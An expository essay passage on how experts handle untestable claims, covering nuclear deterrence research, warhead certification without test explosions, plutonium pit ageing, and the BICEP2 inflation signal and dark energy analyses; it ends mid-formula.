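Fearon argues that better coding would not solve the problem, because states choose which crises to enter. A state that expects a firm response usually stays out, so the few that go ahead tend to be unusually determined. In this invented example, 100 rivals consider challenging each of two defenders:

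| | Firm defender | Doubtful defender |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals that start a crisis | 5 | 50 |
| Rivals that go on to attack | 4 | 20 |
| Success rate once a crisis has started | 20% | 60% |
| Share of all rivals that never attack | 96% | 80% |

The firm defender is much better at preventing attacks, but a researcher who studies only crises will conclude the opposite, because the 95 rivals that never challenged it are missing from the data. Lebow and Stein kept mainly cases with credible threats, the same cases in which Fearon would expect deterrence to fail most often once a crisis has begun.

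*Practicing Coercion* later reanalysed both data sets to identify which conditions were necessary or sufficient for success. It found that Lebow and Stein's data supported the theory more strongly than its proponents' own data did.

### Opposite answers in the same journal

In January 2013 *International Organization* published two articles on whether nuclear weapons help states get their way. One of them, *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013), studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and linked victory to having the larger arsenal. A later analysis of 52 such pairings, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, reports that the state with nuclear superiority was over ten times more likely to achieve its basic goals.

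Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded a change in another state's behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other threats.

The articles conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared them with states that had no nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann also allow that nuclear weapons may be useful for deterrence even if not for making demands. But each article used its own cases and definition of success, so readers could not easily tell how much of the disagreement came from those choices. Climate modellers run a shared set of experiments to avoid this problem. Kroenig's sample is also effectively smaller than its number of pairings, because one crisis can supply several.

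The two sides then criticised each other's work in a series of posts on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. This scrutiny was useful, but Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) wrote in *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism* that scholars still had no consensus. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that this is because nuclear crises work in several ways, so results change with the cases and methods a researcher picks. None of the crises between nuclear-armed states ended in nuclear war, so comparing them cannot show what prevents it.

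### War games

In a war game, people play the leaders of opposing states and respond to each other's moves. Proud Prophet, a secret American exercise that began in June 1983, involved several hundred military and civilian staff. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, made the final decisions for the American side through stand-ins, so that the other players would not know they were involved.

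War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* describes a war game in which Soviet forces attacked West Germany. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet side responded in kind. Both sides moved on to larger weapons and explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered the all-out strike that NATO doctrine called for, and half a billion people died in the game.

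One war game is enough to reveal a weak assumption in a plan. American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. According to Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, Weinberger and Vessey dropped several strategic ideas after it, including the early use of nuclear weapons.

But the game could not show how real Soviet leaders would have behaved. Americans played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as US experts understood them. War Room concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the evidence for this came from other Americans. The game also gives no probability of escalation, because it followed a single path through one scenario. War Room mentions similar outcomes in 2004 and 2018, but the three games cannot show how often crises escalate, because their organisers chose scenarios in which nuclear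 war was a serious possibility.

Researchers can now run the same crisis game many times, changing one thing at a time. In 2023 Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported on one with 580 players. Some groups had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear controls, and some learned that their own controls were vulnerable. Groups that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Groups that were too confident in their cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because their confidence encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

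Repeating the game lets researchers separate the effect of the cyber weapon from the personalities of a few players, but it does not make the players' situation more like a president's. All 580 players know that nobody will die, so they could all act unrealistically in the same way.

### Asking experts for a number

In 2019 Congress ordered a study of how analysts assess the risk of nuclear war. The resulting National Academies report, which does not estimate the risk itself, finds that there is little direct evidence and that analysts often have only expert opinion for some parts of the problem. The National Academies therefore want decision-makers to know how analysts chose the experts and whether those experts represent the range of opinion.

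Experts' estimates of nuclear risk vary widely. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). These forecasters had learned their skill on events that, unlike nuclear war, happen often enough for forecasts to be scored.

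Carnegie held three workshops in 2024 with 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and other experts. Participants read scenarios set in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next. The thresholds included a nuclear alert, the first use of a nuclear weapon in the region and a nuclear attack on a US state. Participants discussed their reasons but kept their estimates private so that nobody would adjust theirs towards someone else's.

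The workshops still revealed what the organisers call "an extraordinary level of uncertainty". Part of the spread comes from multiplying a chain of estimates. If one expert gives each of five steps a 30% chance and another gives each 10%, their final answers differ by a factor of 243. But Carnegie attributes most of the spread to real disagreement about how wars escalate. The discussion was more useful than the final estimates because it drew attention to two neglected ways of reducing the danger: preventing nuclear alerts and easing the pressure to escalate after a first nuclear strike. This fits the National Academies' conclusion that comparing the effects of policies may be more useful than estimating the overall risk.

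Such numbers affect policy even when nobody can check them. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The United States apparently responded with a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia then withdrew its troops and the encirclement never happened, so the forecast can never be scored, even though stating it as a percentage made it clearer.

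### Models and assumptions inside the government

A second volume, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), examines how US agencies assess these risks. Its committee held classified meetings over seven months and found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. Most officials relied on their own judgement, informed by intelligence reports. The National Academies warn that this approach is open to bias and groupthink. It also misses the interaction that deterrence depends on, because intelligence agencies study foreign threats and usually do not analyse how adversaries would respond to American plans.

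Models of a nuclear war's consequences are also incomplete. The Pentagon's models cover immediate military effects, mainly blast, and some fallout. They leave out political, economic and social effects, and nobody has required the agency that maintains the models to fill most of these gaps. A planner who uses them will underestimate the harm that a failure of deterrence would cause.

Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, is the main exception to the lack of overall assessments. Its staff assess the risk that deterrence will fail against each nuclear-armed adversary and update the assessment daily. The commander reports on it to the defense secretary every week, and the president received at least two briefings early in the Ukraine crisis. The assessment is qualitative and does not cover accidental launches. Analysts also watch how adversaries respond to American exercises and statements,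 which lets them learn without waiting for deterrence to fail.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of deterrence can accept most of these criticisms and still ask what governments should do instead. A president in a crisis has to choose with the evidence available, and the risk remains even if no one judges it. Bracken argues that studying hypothetical situations is the only way to learn where conflicts might break out.

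The critics face the same difficulty, because disarmament would also be a bet on an untested theory of how states behave. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory notes that the arguments for missile defence and for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals both depend heavily on the judgement that deterrence is unreliable, and that such judgements usually rest on intuition.

Scouras, in *Reflections*, proposes combining case studies, expert estimates, engineering-style risk analysis and the theory of complex systems, since none of them is enough on its own. This is sensible, but the methods are less independent than they appear, because the same few crises supply the case histories, shape the experts' opinions and inspire the scenarios for war games. The need to decide is a good reason to use the best reasoning available, but it does not make that reasoning any more reliable.

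### Review and secrecy

Academic work on deterrence gets ordinary scrutiny. Researchers publish their lists of cases, and opponents recode the cases and argue in public. This exposes weak assumptions, though it seldom settles the main question.

Government assessments get much less scrutiny. In the National Academies' second volume, the committee did not evaluate how well agencies had carried out their analyses. It found that other agencies either did not know about Strategic Command's assessment or dismissed it, and warned that the tool might be "underscrutinized". The committee accepted that sources and some methods must stay secret, but thought outside experts could review the general approach.

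Secrecy also delays corrections. The US government has released the official report on Proud Prophet with so much blacked out that most of what we know about it comes from a few participants. In 1983 Soviet leaders may have feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. The president's intelligence advisory board later concluded that the danger had been serious, but its assessment stayed secret until late 2015, according to The National Interest's *Russia And America Barely Avoided An Horrific Nuclear War In 1983*. Anyone who listed nuclear crises before then had to do so without it.

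## Certifying nuclear warheads without test explosions

Nobody can safely test whether nuclear deterrence works, but a government can investigate whether its warheads would explode if used. Until 1992, the United States could do this by detonating one underground. It has since observed a moratorium on nuclear test explosions, but its weapons continue to age. Their plutonium decays, their chemical explosives deteriorate, and engineers replace worn parts with new ones that may not be identical.

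The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, runs a programme called stockpile stewardship as the substitute for test explosions. Two of its laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, design the nuclear explosives. A third, Sandia, engineers the electronics and other non-nuclear parts, which it can still test in the ordinary way.

The nuclear explosive is the hard part to certify. It works in two stages. In the "primary", chemical explosives crush a plutonium shell, called a pit, until a nuclear chain reaction starts. The energy from this explosion sets off the larger "secondary". If the primary is too weak, the secondary will not work properly.

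### The yearly assessment

The laboratories assess every type of warhead each year, in four main steps:

1. Surveillance. Technicians take apart a sample of warheads and examine the parts. An unexpected defect can lead to a "significant finding investigation".
2. Experiments. Scientists crush a stand-in metal with explosives, or compress real plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, which makes the experiment "subcritical". They also use lasers to reproduce the temperatures and pressures inside a warhead.
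3. Simulation. Computer codes combine the results into a model of the explosion. Designers check the codes against hindcasts of the country's roughly 1,000 past nuclear tests.
4. Judgement. The director of each laboratory writes a letter stating whether the weapons are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing.

The process turns up problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reported 90 known "exceptions and limitations" in US nuclear weapons. Of these, 30 concerned safety, 15 reliability and 13 performance. Officials told GAO that none was serious enough to remove a weapon from the stockpile.

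Under the law, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, a director who wants a nuclear test must identify the test in their report and explain why nothing else would resolve the problem. Directors must also list any tests that would be useful but not necessary. The secretaries of energy and defense can add comments but must pass the reports to the president unchanged. Governments have more power over the IPCC's summaries, which they negotiate line by line.

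### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have used quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) to organise much of this evidence. They divide the explosion into stages, or "gates", that the weapon must pass. The margin, *M*, is the distance between the expected performance at a gate and the failure threshold. *U* is the uncertainty in that distance. The higher the ratio *M*/*U*, the more confident the designers can be.

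The National Academies' *Overview* of the method, from a 2009 report, gives the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and a firing system that supplies 150, give or take 10. The margin, *M*, is therefore 50 volts, the uncertainty, *U*, is 15 volts, and the ratio of *M* to *U* is 3.3. Engineers can measure these numbers by firing detonators, but they have to calculate most of the equivalent numbers for a warhead's primary.

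In this invented example, a primary needs a performance of at least 100 to set off the secondary:

| | Expected performance | *M* | *U* | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead | 130 | 30 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Ageing doubles the uncertainty | 130 | 30 | 24 | 1.25 |
| Ageing also weakens the primary | 120 | 20 | 24 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the warhead's expected performance is unchanged, but the confidence ratio has halved because the designers know less about the warhead. In the third row, failure is within the range of uncertainty.

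The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because *U* is itself an estimate. When the National Academies examined the method, the laboratories had no agreed definition of *U*, and some figures represented one standard deviation while others represented two. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.25 means an 11% chance of failure when *U* is one standard deviation and 0.6% when it is two.

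The method has still had practical benefits. The W88, a submarine-launched warhead, combines a high yield with a low weight, which left its primary with a small margin. The National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* reports that the analysis led Los Alamos to make two design changes to increase that margin and helped the laboratory close an investigation that had been open for nine years.

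### Rivals, red teams and outsiders

A nuclear test was "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Without tests, the laboratories rely much more on people to find mistakes.

Each laboratory director must appoint a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories to challenge the yearly assessment. The NNSA may also set up a team from the rival design laboratory to evaluate a warhead independently. This team gets all the surveillance and test data and runs its own calculations and experiments. Strategic Command also has advisers who review the laboratories' work and report through the military.

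In 2015 the National Academies called peer review at the laboratories "healthy and robust", although Los Alamos and Livermore lacked written guidance on when to hold most reviews and how to respond to them. Rival teams can expose errors that come from one laboratory's codes or habits, much as comparing models does in climate science. But the teams draw on the same archive of tests, and many of the military's advisers are retired weapon designers. The National Academies thought outsiders could review the laboratories' approach but not redo the analysis, because few people elsewhere have the expertise.

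The best-known outside reviewer is JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON reviewed QMU in 2004, but its most disputed work concerns how long plutonium pits last.

### How long a pit lasts

Radioactive decay gradually damages plutonium, though some of the damage reverses on its own. A pit reaches the end of its life when ageing has reduced the weapon's margin by an unacceptable amount, so its lifetime depends on the weapon as well as the metal.

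It also depends heavily on a rate of change that is hard to measure. Suppose the designers of the invented warhead will accept a ratio as low as 2, and *U* stays at 12. The margin can then fall by 6 units. This takes 120 years if the warhead loses 0.05 units a year, but only 60 if it loses 0.1.

Until 2006, US officials estimated that plutonium pits, the cores of warhead primaries, would last 45 to 60 years. The weapons laboratories then concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to an NNSA statement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). The JASON advisory group reviewed the same work and judged that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". In 2012, Livermore reported that plutonium is stable for at least 150 years, according to the Los Alamos Study Group (2012).

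No plutonium pit is 150 years old, because people first made plutonium in the 1940s, so researchers age samples artificially by adding an isotope of plutonium that decays faster. This only approximates natural ageing, because the metal has less time to recover from each year's worth of damage.

JASON was more cautious in a two-page 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. It saw no impending problem, but warned that the computer codes might be "out of their domain of validity" for aged pits. It also found that the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority. JASON urged the government to restart pit production "as expeditiously as possible", because even in the best case some pits would be 80 years old before replacements were ready.

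The letter helped justify an expensive building programme, but outsiders could not check its reasoning because the detailed findings were secret. Stephen Young of the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the letter "provides no data at all on anything", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020). JASON's concern about the codes was reasonable, though, because the pits now in the stockpile are older than any evaluated in underground tests (GAO, 2024).

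JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the latest review, reports that researchers began to see some effects of ageing after 2010, but that the changes are gradual and "do not call into question present weapons performance". The public summary gives no new lifetime estimate. JASON expects the laboratories to produce updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon by fiscal year 2030, and warns against relying on statistical analyses of old data collected for other purposes unless outside experts have rigorously reviewed those analyses.

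*Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang 2026) suggests that slow aging may complicate the case for making pits on a large scale. One of the two planned factories has a provisional cost of $25 billion. JASON still wants the country to be able to make pits, as insurance against later problems. The evidence supports confidence in today's pits more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of how long they will last. Because a factory takes so long to build, the government may have to decide whether to build one before the pits' lifetime is clear.

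### What the uncertainty figure leaves out

The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* calls the method "sound and valuable" but describes serious gaps. The most important is that *U* can include only the uncertainties that someone has identified and estimated. The codes model some physical processes crudely and omit others, some of which may matter without anyone knowing it. In the invented example, an unknown effect that reduced performance by 31 units would make the new warhead fail, despite its ratio of 2.5.

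Designers also adjust the codes to fit past tests. Four adjustable numbers, known as "knobs", stand in for processes that physicists do not understand in detail. The National Academies called them, taken together, the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. A code's match with past tests is therefore weaker evidence that its predictions are accurate, as with tuned climate models.

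A single probability of failure also doesn't show whether warheads would fail independently or all together. If 10% of warheads fail because of random manufacturing faults, using two against a target raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99%. If there is instead a 10% chance that every warhead fails because scientists have misjudged a property of plutonium, the chance of success stays at 90% however many are used. Keeping several types of warhead gives some protection against such a shared fault.

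The National Academies found that in the 2007 assessment, the laboratories had applied QMU explicitly only to the most important measure for each warhead. Their practice may have improved in the many years since, but JASON's 2019 warning shows that doubts about the codes persisted.

Expert judgement has to fill the remaining gaps, and the people with the most relevant experience are leaving. In 2015 the National Academies expected the number of laboratory scientists and engineers with hands-on experience of weapon design and nuclear testing to reach zero "in the next decade or so". Someone who joined at 25 in the year of the last test is now about 59. Younger designers can study the old results, but they have never seen a nuclear test prove their own predictions wrong. As of 2015, the laboratories had also held no full design competition since 1992. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*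 (2026) found that the NNSA had still not fully analysed its future needs for scientific staff.

### The argument over resuming tests

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The laboratory directors had completed their yearly certification only weeks earlier, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*.

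*Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) argues that Russia and China have been testing secretly and gaining an advantage. A US official alleged in February 2026 that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. International monitors had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) replies that the available data do not conclusively show a nuclear explosion. Russia and China deny the allegations.

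Schneider also makes the technical argument that even a test limited to the force of 500 tons of TNT would let scientists study the ignition of the gas that boosts a primary, one of the most important steps in the explosion. For similar reasons, the laboratories asked in 1995 for a treaty that would permit small tests, but the government sought a complete ban.

Test explosions would be most useful for detecting faults shared by all warheads of a type. One successful full test would largely rule out a flaw that makes every such warhead fail, but would provide little evidence about a random fault in one warhead out of ten. Simulations are weakest at detecting shared faults, because an error in the physics can affect every calculation.

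The main argument against testing is that the United States would probably gain less than its rivals. It already has data from about 1,000 tests, and experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey 2025) say that renewed US testing would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. Kimball adds that the laboratories have confirmed year after year that they have no technical need for explosive tests. This is strong evidence that the laboratories have found no problem that requires a test, but it doesn't rule out a problem they have missed.

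Government statements about testing have conflicted since the announcement. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the planned tests "noncritical explosions", Fortune (2025) reported. But an internal NNSA document from February 2026 contained a plan to carry out the president's order by the end of 2028. In May, Wright said the country did not need explosive testing, though the president could choose it for other reasons, according to Salem's *Wright* (2026). In July, GAO still described the moratorium as in force.

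A quick test might not be very informative. The NNSA must be ready to conduct one within 36 months, but only with limited diagnostics, according to the Arms Control Association's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*. With few instruments, scientists could see whether the device worked but would learn much less about why.

Better monitoring could address the suspicion of cheating without requiring a nuclear test. On 30 September the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the US and China to visit each other's nuclear sites.

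### What the assurance rests on

Confidence in the warheads rests on known physics, a tested design and a defined threshold for failure. The physics is incomplete, as the four knobs show, but the tested design makes up for much of this. Designers have to predict how ageing and new parts will change the performance of a design that has already worked, rather than predict a nuclear explosion from first principles. The threshold defines how much change is too much.

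This advantage shrinks as a warhead differs more from the tested version. In 2007 the NNSA warned that small changes from repeated refurbishment would add up. It proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, based on tested weapons but identical to none of them. Its wider margins would have reduced the risk from accumulated changes, but the design itself would have been untested. Congress refused to fund the warhead for 2008.

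The NNSA is returning to new designs. Its head told Congress that the agency would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). The agency intends to demonstrate novel weapon systems within two years and deliver them within another two. The National Academies found no clear way to measure how close a new problem is to past tests, so experts have to judge whether the old evidence still applies. A high *M*/*U* cannot settle that question, because designers calculate it with the same codes.

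## Cosmic inflation and the BICEP2 signal

Cosmology's hardest claims concern the remote past, regions too distant to observe, and the far future. A government that loses confidence in its warhead simulations could resume nuclear tests, but nobody can rerun the beginning of the universe. Cosmologists lack decisive tests, as climate scientists and deterrence theorists do, but they can usually wait for better data because no government has to act on these claims.

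### What inflation claims

Inflation is the theory that the universe expanded at a nearly exponential rate during the first tiny fraction of a second. Physicists developed it around 1980 to explain features of the universe that the older big bang theory did not. For example, opposite sides of the sky have almost the same temperature, although in the older theory they had never been in contact. Inflation would explain the match because everything we can see would have grown from one tiny region whose parts had been in contact.

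Most of the evidence for inflation comes from the cosmic microwave background, light that has been travelling since the universe was about 380,000 years old. In the simplest models, inflation stretched quantum fluctuations into ripples of density, which later grew into galaxies. These models predict that space is very nearly flat and that the ripples are slightly stronger on larger scales. Cosmologists describe this difference in strength with a number, *n*ₛ, which would be 1 if the ripples were equally strong on all scales. Balkenhol, Camphuis and colleagues (2025) estimate it at 0.968 ± 0.003 in *Inflation at the End of 2025*.

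Other parts of the theory cannot be tested directly. Inflation involves energies almost a trillion times higher than those in the largest particle collider. In many versions, called "eternal" inflation, inflation stopped in our region but continues elsewhere and keeps producing new regions. Together these regions are called a multiverse, and we cannot directly observe the ones outside our own.

### A signal from the South Pole

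Inflation should also have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern, called "B-modes", in the polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate) of the microwave background. The ratio *r* compares the strength of the gravitational waves with that of the density ripples. It is proportional to the fourth power of the energy at which inflation happened, so a tenth of the energy gives an *r* 10,000 times smaller.

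BICEP2, a small telescope at the South Pole, observed about 1% of the sky from 2010 to 2012. In March 2014, before peer review, its team announced that it had found B-modes from primordial gravitational waves, with *r* near 0.2. The published version, *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014), reports the signal at a significance of 7 standard deviations (7σ). If there were no gravitational waves, chance would produce a signal this strong only about three times in a trillion.

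That calculation left out dust. Dust grains in our galaxy line up with its magnetic field and emit polarised light, which also contains B-modes. Dust is much brighter at high frequencies, but BICEP2 observed at only one, 150 gigahertz (GHz), so it could not identify dust this way. The team relied on models instead, and the answer depended heavily on *p*, the polarised share of the dust's light. In one model, the *r* left after subtracting dust was about 0.20 − 13*p*²:

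| Polarised share of the dust's light | Remaining *r* |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 |
| 8.5% | 0.11 |
| 12.4% | 0 |

The team took its 5% figure from a preliminary map by Europe's Planck satellite, shown at a conference. Planck had measured polarised dust across the whole sky, but its data had not yet been released, according to *Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)* (2026).

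The team also compared its signal with 100 GHz data from an earlier telescope, but this comparison disfavored dust as the source at only 1.7σ. In 45 of 500 simulations in which dust caused the whole signal, the result looked even less like dust than the real one did. The direct evidence against dust was therefore far weaker than the headline figure of 7σ suggested.

### The critics and the joint analysis

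Outside criticism appeared within about two months. In *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region*, Flauger, Hill and Spergel (2014) pointed out that the conference map was not meant for quantitative use. The map probably included unpolarised infrared light from other sources, which made the dust look less polarised than it was. They also found that dust without gravitational waves fitted the 150 GHz data as well as gravitational waves without dust.

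*A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (Mortonson and Seljak, 2014) let the amount of dust vary freely. The analysis favoured no gravitational waves and put *r* below 0.11. Both groups could work quickly because the BICEP2 team had put its main measurements online. In the paper it published in June, the team dropped the dust model built directly from the conference map and acknowledged that dust might explain the entire signal.

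Meanwhile the Keck Array, a set of similar telescopes at the South Pole, confirmed the B-modes. But it observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency as BICEP2, so dust would have looked the same to both instruments, and the replication could not show whether the signal came from inflation or dust.

In September, *Planck intermediate results. XXX. The angular power spectrum of polarized dust emission* (2014) reported enough dust to account for the BICEP2 signal, though the uncertainty was large. The Planck and BICEP2 teams then combined their data. Unlike most adversarial collaborations, theirs had measurements that could separate the rival explanations.

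Dust is about 25 times brighter in Planck's 353 GHz map than in BICEP2's. If *C* is the pattern from the microwave background and *D* is the dust pattern at 150 GHz, then:

BICEP2 map = *C* + *D*

Planck map = *C* + 25*D*

Multiplying the BICEP2 map by itself and averaging over the patch gives *C*² + *D*², because the patterns *C* and *D* are unrelated and their product averages to roughly zero. Multiplying the BICEP2 map by the Planck map and averaging gives *C*² + 25*D*². Subtracting one twenty-fifth of the second result from the first removes the dust and leaves 0.96*C*².

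*A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (Ade, Aghanim and colleagues, 2015) used a fuller method for its main result, but this simple subtraction gave a similar answer. The analysis detected dust at 5.1σ and found no significant evidence of gravitational waves. The 95% confidence upper limit on *r* was 0.12. The most likely value was about 0.05, but a universe without gravitational waves would produce evidence at least that strong about 8% of the time.

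The correction took less than a year. Peer review helped soften the paper's claims, but settling the question required data from a second instrument that observed at other frequencies.

### What the data now rule out

The limit has kept falling. *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025) lists later limits of 0.09, 0.062 and 0.036 from the BICEP and Keck telescopes. The last uses data up to 2018 and was still the programme's latest published result in August, according to *Status of BICEP Array and Integration of the 220/270 GHz Receiver* (Steiger, Ade and colleagues, 2026). An analysis that added more Planck data lowered the limit to 0.032, the tightest measured on the same scale. The BICEP team is preparing a result with data up to 2024 and hopes to reduce the uncertainty in *r* from 0.009 to about 0.001 by 2034.

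Dust remains a problem. In *Do We Have Sufficient Knowledge of the Galactic Foreground Emission*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that most models are too simple because they assume a single kind of dust along each line of sight. They recommend observing at more frequencies.

The limit is already low enough to reject some well-known models. Most versions of inflation involve a field that loses energy like a ball rolling down a slope, and the shape of the slope determines *r* and *n*ₛ. Balkenhol and colleagues compared several shapes with the data, first using the microwave background alone and then adding a map of galaxies from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona. The table shows how far each model is from the data:

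| Model | Microwave background only | With DESI |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting simple model with a bowl-shaped slope | 4.8σ | 3.9σ |
| Starobinsky inflation, whose slope flattens into a plateau | 2.0σ | 3.9σ |
| Higgs inflation, which also has a plateau | 1.3σ | 2.9σ |

The bowl-shaped models fit the data poorly with or without DESI. The case against Starobinsky inflation, long a favourite, depends on DESI, whose data have a slight, unexplained disagreement with the microwave background. Balkenhol and colleagues therefore advise caution, and note that details of how inflation ended could change the predictions.

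The result also depends on the rest of the cosmological model. Hložek (2026), in *Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum*, reports that the data exclude Starobinsky inflation at about 95% confidence in the standard six-parameter model, but allow it when three more parameters, including neutrino masses, are added.

### Can inflation fail a test?

Anna Ijjas, Paul Steinhardt and Abraham Loeb argued in 2013, and again in *Scientific American* in 2017, that inflation is too flexible to test. Theorists can change the slope of inflation's energy curve or the starting conditions to fit almost any observation. In eternal inflation, every possible outcome happens somewhere, so the critics say the theory predicts nothing in particular. Steinhardt was one of inflation's early developers but now favours a rival theory in which the universe goes through cycles.

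Guth, Kaiser and Nomura replied in *Inflationary Paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) that inflation makes specific predictions, including flatness and the tilt of the ripples, and that Planck's data match them very well. In 2017 they and Andrei Linde answered the magazine article in a letter signed by 33 physicists. They described inflation as a class of models that scientists test one by one, and compared it with the standard model of particle physics, which also contains many numbers that only experiments can supply.

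Signatures are weak evidence. Chowdhury, Martin and colleagues (2019) make the same point about inflation's popularity in *Inflation after Planck*, although they too conclude that Planck's data strengthened the theory.

The charge of flexibility fails against single models but is much stronger against the whole class. One of the simplest models, with a slope shaped like a parabola, predicted an *r* of about 0.14, roughly four times the current limit. But no upper limit on *r* can exclude every version of inflation, because lowering its energy makes *r* arbitrarily small. In the 1990s, when measurements suggested that space was not flat, some theorists built versions of inflation to match. Balkenhol and colleagues also identify a family of models that can match the measured tilt with or without DESI data, so losing Starobinsky inflation would count little against the class.

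Particle physics shows that a model with adjustable numbers can still be tested. Physicists agreed on one standard model, measured its numbers, and then used it to predict the results of further experiments, but they have not agreed on one model of inflation.

A class of models can still lose support gradually. Suppose someone thinks inflation is 80% likely, gives it a 40% chance of producing an *r* above today's limit, and believes that the alternatives produce no detectable gravitational waves. The lack of a detection should lower their 80% to about 71%. This works only if they commit to the 40% in advance, because a supporter who decides afterwards that inflation always implied a small *r* can avoid lowering the estimate.

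The multiverse objection also depends on the version of inflation. If the field can roll down only one slope, almost every region should end up with similar ripples, so the unseen regions hardly affect the prediction. If there are many slopes, the prediction depends on how to count an infinite number of regions, and physicists haven't agreed on a method.

The critics' theory may also be flexible. Linde (2014), in *Inflationary Cosmology after Planck 2013*, recounts that Steinhardt lost a bet on Planck's results, then published a paper three weeks after their release arguing that they supported the cyclic theory. Linde is not a neutral source, but the story shows why both sides should write down their predictions before the data arrive.

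### Blind analysis and the future of dark energy

Researchers can also bias the analysis without meaning to. They may keep looking for mistakes while a result seems wrong and stop when it seems right. In a blind analysis, they hide the result from themselves until they have finalized the method.

DESI measures how the universe has expanded, using a characteristic distance between galaxies as a ruler. This helps researchers study dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion. For the first year of data, the DESI team hid the result in these steps:

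1. A random number picked one of a list of possible behaviours of dark energy, and the software stored the number in a separate file.
2. The software shifted the measured positions of the galaxies to imitate that behaviour.
3. Analysts developed and tested their methods on the altered data, with the same hidden shift after every update.
4. Once the methods were final, the team analysed the real positions.

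*DESI 2024 II* (2024) describes how the team chose and stored the random number. *Validating the Galaxy and Quasar Catalog-Level Blinding Scheme* (2024) reports that the scheme effectively concealed the true values in a test with 16 different hidden shifts on simulated galaxies.

In March 2025 the DESI team reported results from three years of data. Combined with measurements of the microwave background, the results favoured dark energy that changes over time, with a significance of 3.1σ. Adding data on exploding stars, which also reveal distances, gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which of three collections the team used. Physicists usually require 5σ before they claim a discovery. Hiding DESI's own measurement from the analysts cannot remove this spread, because the spread comes from other teams' data.

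Blinding would not have prevented BICEP2's mistake either. The team trusted a poor estimate of the dust, and a blind analysis could have used the same estimate.

*TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong, 2026), a more recent blind analysis, used 11 distant quasars whose light was bent by the gravity of galaxies. It combined these with data from DESI and supernovae and found evidence against constant dark energy at 2.3 to 2.5σ. This is not independent confirmation, because it includes the same DESI data.

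Even a firm detection of change would not settle the universe's far future. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. A common formula is:

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

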